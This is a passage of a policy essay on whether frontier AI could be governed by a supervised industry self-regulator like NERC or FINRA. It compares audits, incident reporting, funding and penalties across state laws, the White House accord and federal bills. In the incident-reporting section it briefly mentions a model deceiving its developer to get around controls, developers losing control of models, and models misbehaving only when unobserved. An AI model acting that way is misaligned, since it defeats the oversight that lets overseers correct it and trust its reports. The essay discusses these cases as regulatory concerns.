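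A state-backed project might include such a bargain, as a defender of concentration could argue. But the Defense Department's study of the Bell System suggests that a government may struggle to supervise the only organisation that understands the technology.

### Who wants a NERC for AI?

Several people have proposed copying the arrangement in which an industry body writes the rules under a public agency's oversight. Lawyers call such a body a supervised self-regulatory organisation. The usual examples are NERC, under FERC, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

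Christopher Covino, an adviser on cybersecurity policy, compared AI regulation with regulation of the grid in CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, written after the Senate published its plans for AI in May 2024. He thought a self-regulator could win support from Republicans and industry where a new government agency would not, and that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into one. Covino expected valid complaints about lax standards and industry control, and wanted a technically competent agency in charge. He also noted that self-regulation on the grid had taken decades to develop.

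Two years later, the idea had powerful backers. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" and listed NERC first among its examples. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body like FINRA. Developers would show it new models 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a similar plan that would put the new body under the SEC.

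Other leading companies preferred different arrangements. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release, like the agency that certifies aircraft, Axios reported. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* asked Congress to build on laws that California, New York and Illinois had already passed.

Opponents doubt that companies should write the rules. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards (ARI 2026). NERC's history gives them some support. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman 2024) calls NERC a "peculiar institution" and notes that public scrutiny of it faded along with the memory of the Texas blackout.

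### What would such a body need?

NERC's standards work best where engineers can measure compliance, such as by checking the distance between a branch and a wire. AI has few comparable measurements. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon score near the maximum on tests, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate may be out of date once the developer changes the model.

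They recommend certifying a company's processes and monitoring it continuously instead of relying on a single test result. NERC's tree standard already combines both approaches. An early AI standard could specify who may copy a model's weights, which tests must come before release and who has the authority to stop a training run. But process rules can fail, as they did in 2021, when many power plants froze even though their owners had written winter plans.

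Incident reports would give the body something to learn from, as the FCC's compulsory outage reports did for telephones. The version of the FRONTIER Act that members of the House introduced in July 2026 would have required AI developers to report critical incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists three kinds that would count even if nobody was hurt:

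- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this
- a developer loses control of a model

Under the July text, a report had to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The government would have had no power to demand documents. FCC investigators were able to discover that AT&T had ignored its own testing procedures in 2024 because they did more than receive a notice. A fall in reports could also be misleading, because it might mean either that developers had built better-behaved models or that models had learned to misbehave only when nobody was watching.

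Auditors need to see more than the company chooses to show them. NERC's regional auditors can check which trees a utility's crews actually cleared. Google proposes that auditors review a predefined set of documents, that companies can fix problems before the report is final, and that the report stay confidential. Confidentiality makes sense for security flaws, but auditors who see only prepared documents would probably miss problems comparable to a 14-year-old tree under a power line.

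Thomas found that the proposals said least about enforcement, including who would check compliance and what would happen if a developer contested a finding. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a body whose staff would audit companies throughout a model's life and a public agency that could suspend a model or impose large fines. Fines alone would have to be huge to make companies careful. In the hypothetical race between two AI companies, a $30 billion fine made care worthwhile. That is about twenty thousand times NERC's maximum daily fine per violation. The power to delay a release would probably matter more to a company in a hurry.

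The public overseer's powers also matter. FERC cannot write a standard itself, but the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. Thomas would let the AI overseer set a deadline and impose its own rule if the industry failed to respond adequately. He would also give independent members a majority on the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from industry. All of NERC's trustees come from outside the companies it regulates.

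Since Congress designed the NERC arrangement in 2005, the Supreme Court has allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the agency overseeing a self-regulator may follow the wishes of whichever administration is in office. Thomas therefore wants the self-regulator's board to be the source of independence. The risk of political influence is a reason to prefer a private body, but it also makes capture by industry more dangerous, because the agency meant to correct that body may be under political pressure to leave it alone.

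Funding is another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues compare a body funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want neutral funding for writing the standards, with companies paying only for shared testing tools. Thomas would instead charge computing providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its funding.

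A joint body would also need protection from antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* calls the main legal limit on self-regulation. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the President could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability.

### The rules at the end of 2026

No American law or agreement has yet created a body like NERC for AI. The table compares four arrangements on the parts such a body would need. The NERC column describes the current rules, not those of 2003.

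| | NERC standards | Illinois law | White House accord | SAFE AI Act, a draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standards | NERC, with FERC's approval | Each company, in a published framework | Each company | The government |
| Who checks | Regional bodies | An independent auditor, every year | An auditor the company hires | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Penalties | Over $1.5 million per violation per day | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None | Civil penalties |
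| Status | Binding since 2007 | Binding from 2027, audits from 2028 | Voluntary | Not law |

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. These are real safeguards, but the audit tests a company against its own framework. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* contrasts this with a federal draft from earlier in 2026 that would also have had auditors judge whether the company's precautions were adequate.

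The Ohio blackout shows why the difference matters. FirstEnergy had set itself a looser voltage limit than most of its neighbours, so an auditor who checked only that limit could have passed the company.

The states' reporting rules are stronger. Illinois will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline as 72 hours in New York, from January 2027, and 15 days in California, where the rule is already in force. According to Wilson Sonsini, the attorney general seeks the fines in all three states, and people who are harmed generally cannot sue under these laws. None of the states has anything like NERC's regional staff, who check one industry full time.

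The White House accord depends on companies' promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed it on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list Musk's company as xAI, while later reports call it SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

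The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors, form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies face no penalty for missing a date. In this respect the accord resembles NERC's operating policies before 2007, although NERC's members, unlike these companies, had common policies.

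The federal government has also used its power case by case. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department imposed export controls to force Anthropic to disable a new model, Fable 5, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by mid-October the administration had a framework for approving models but had not published it. Such a system can stop a dangerous model, but developers cannot prepare for standards they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly.

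Three bills in Congress would put the government's role into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models.

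Of the three, the SAFE AI Act differs most from NERC, because government experts would write the standards and do the testing. It also addresses racing directly, since the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The electricity rules needed no equivalent because no utility became dangerous by improving too quickly.

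*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, as saying "No industry gets to police itself." But the electric power industry policed itself for almost forty years. Under the SAFE AI draft, the authority to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.
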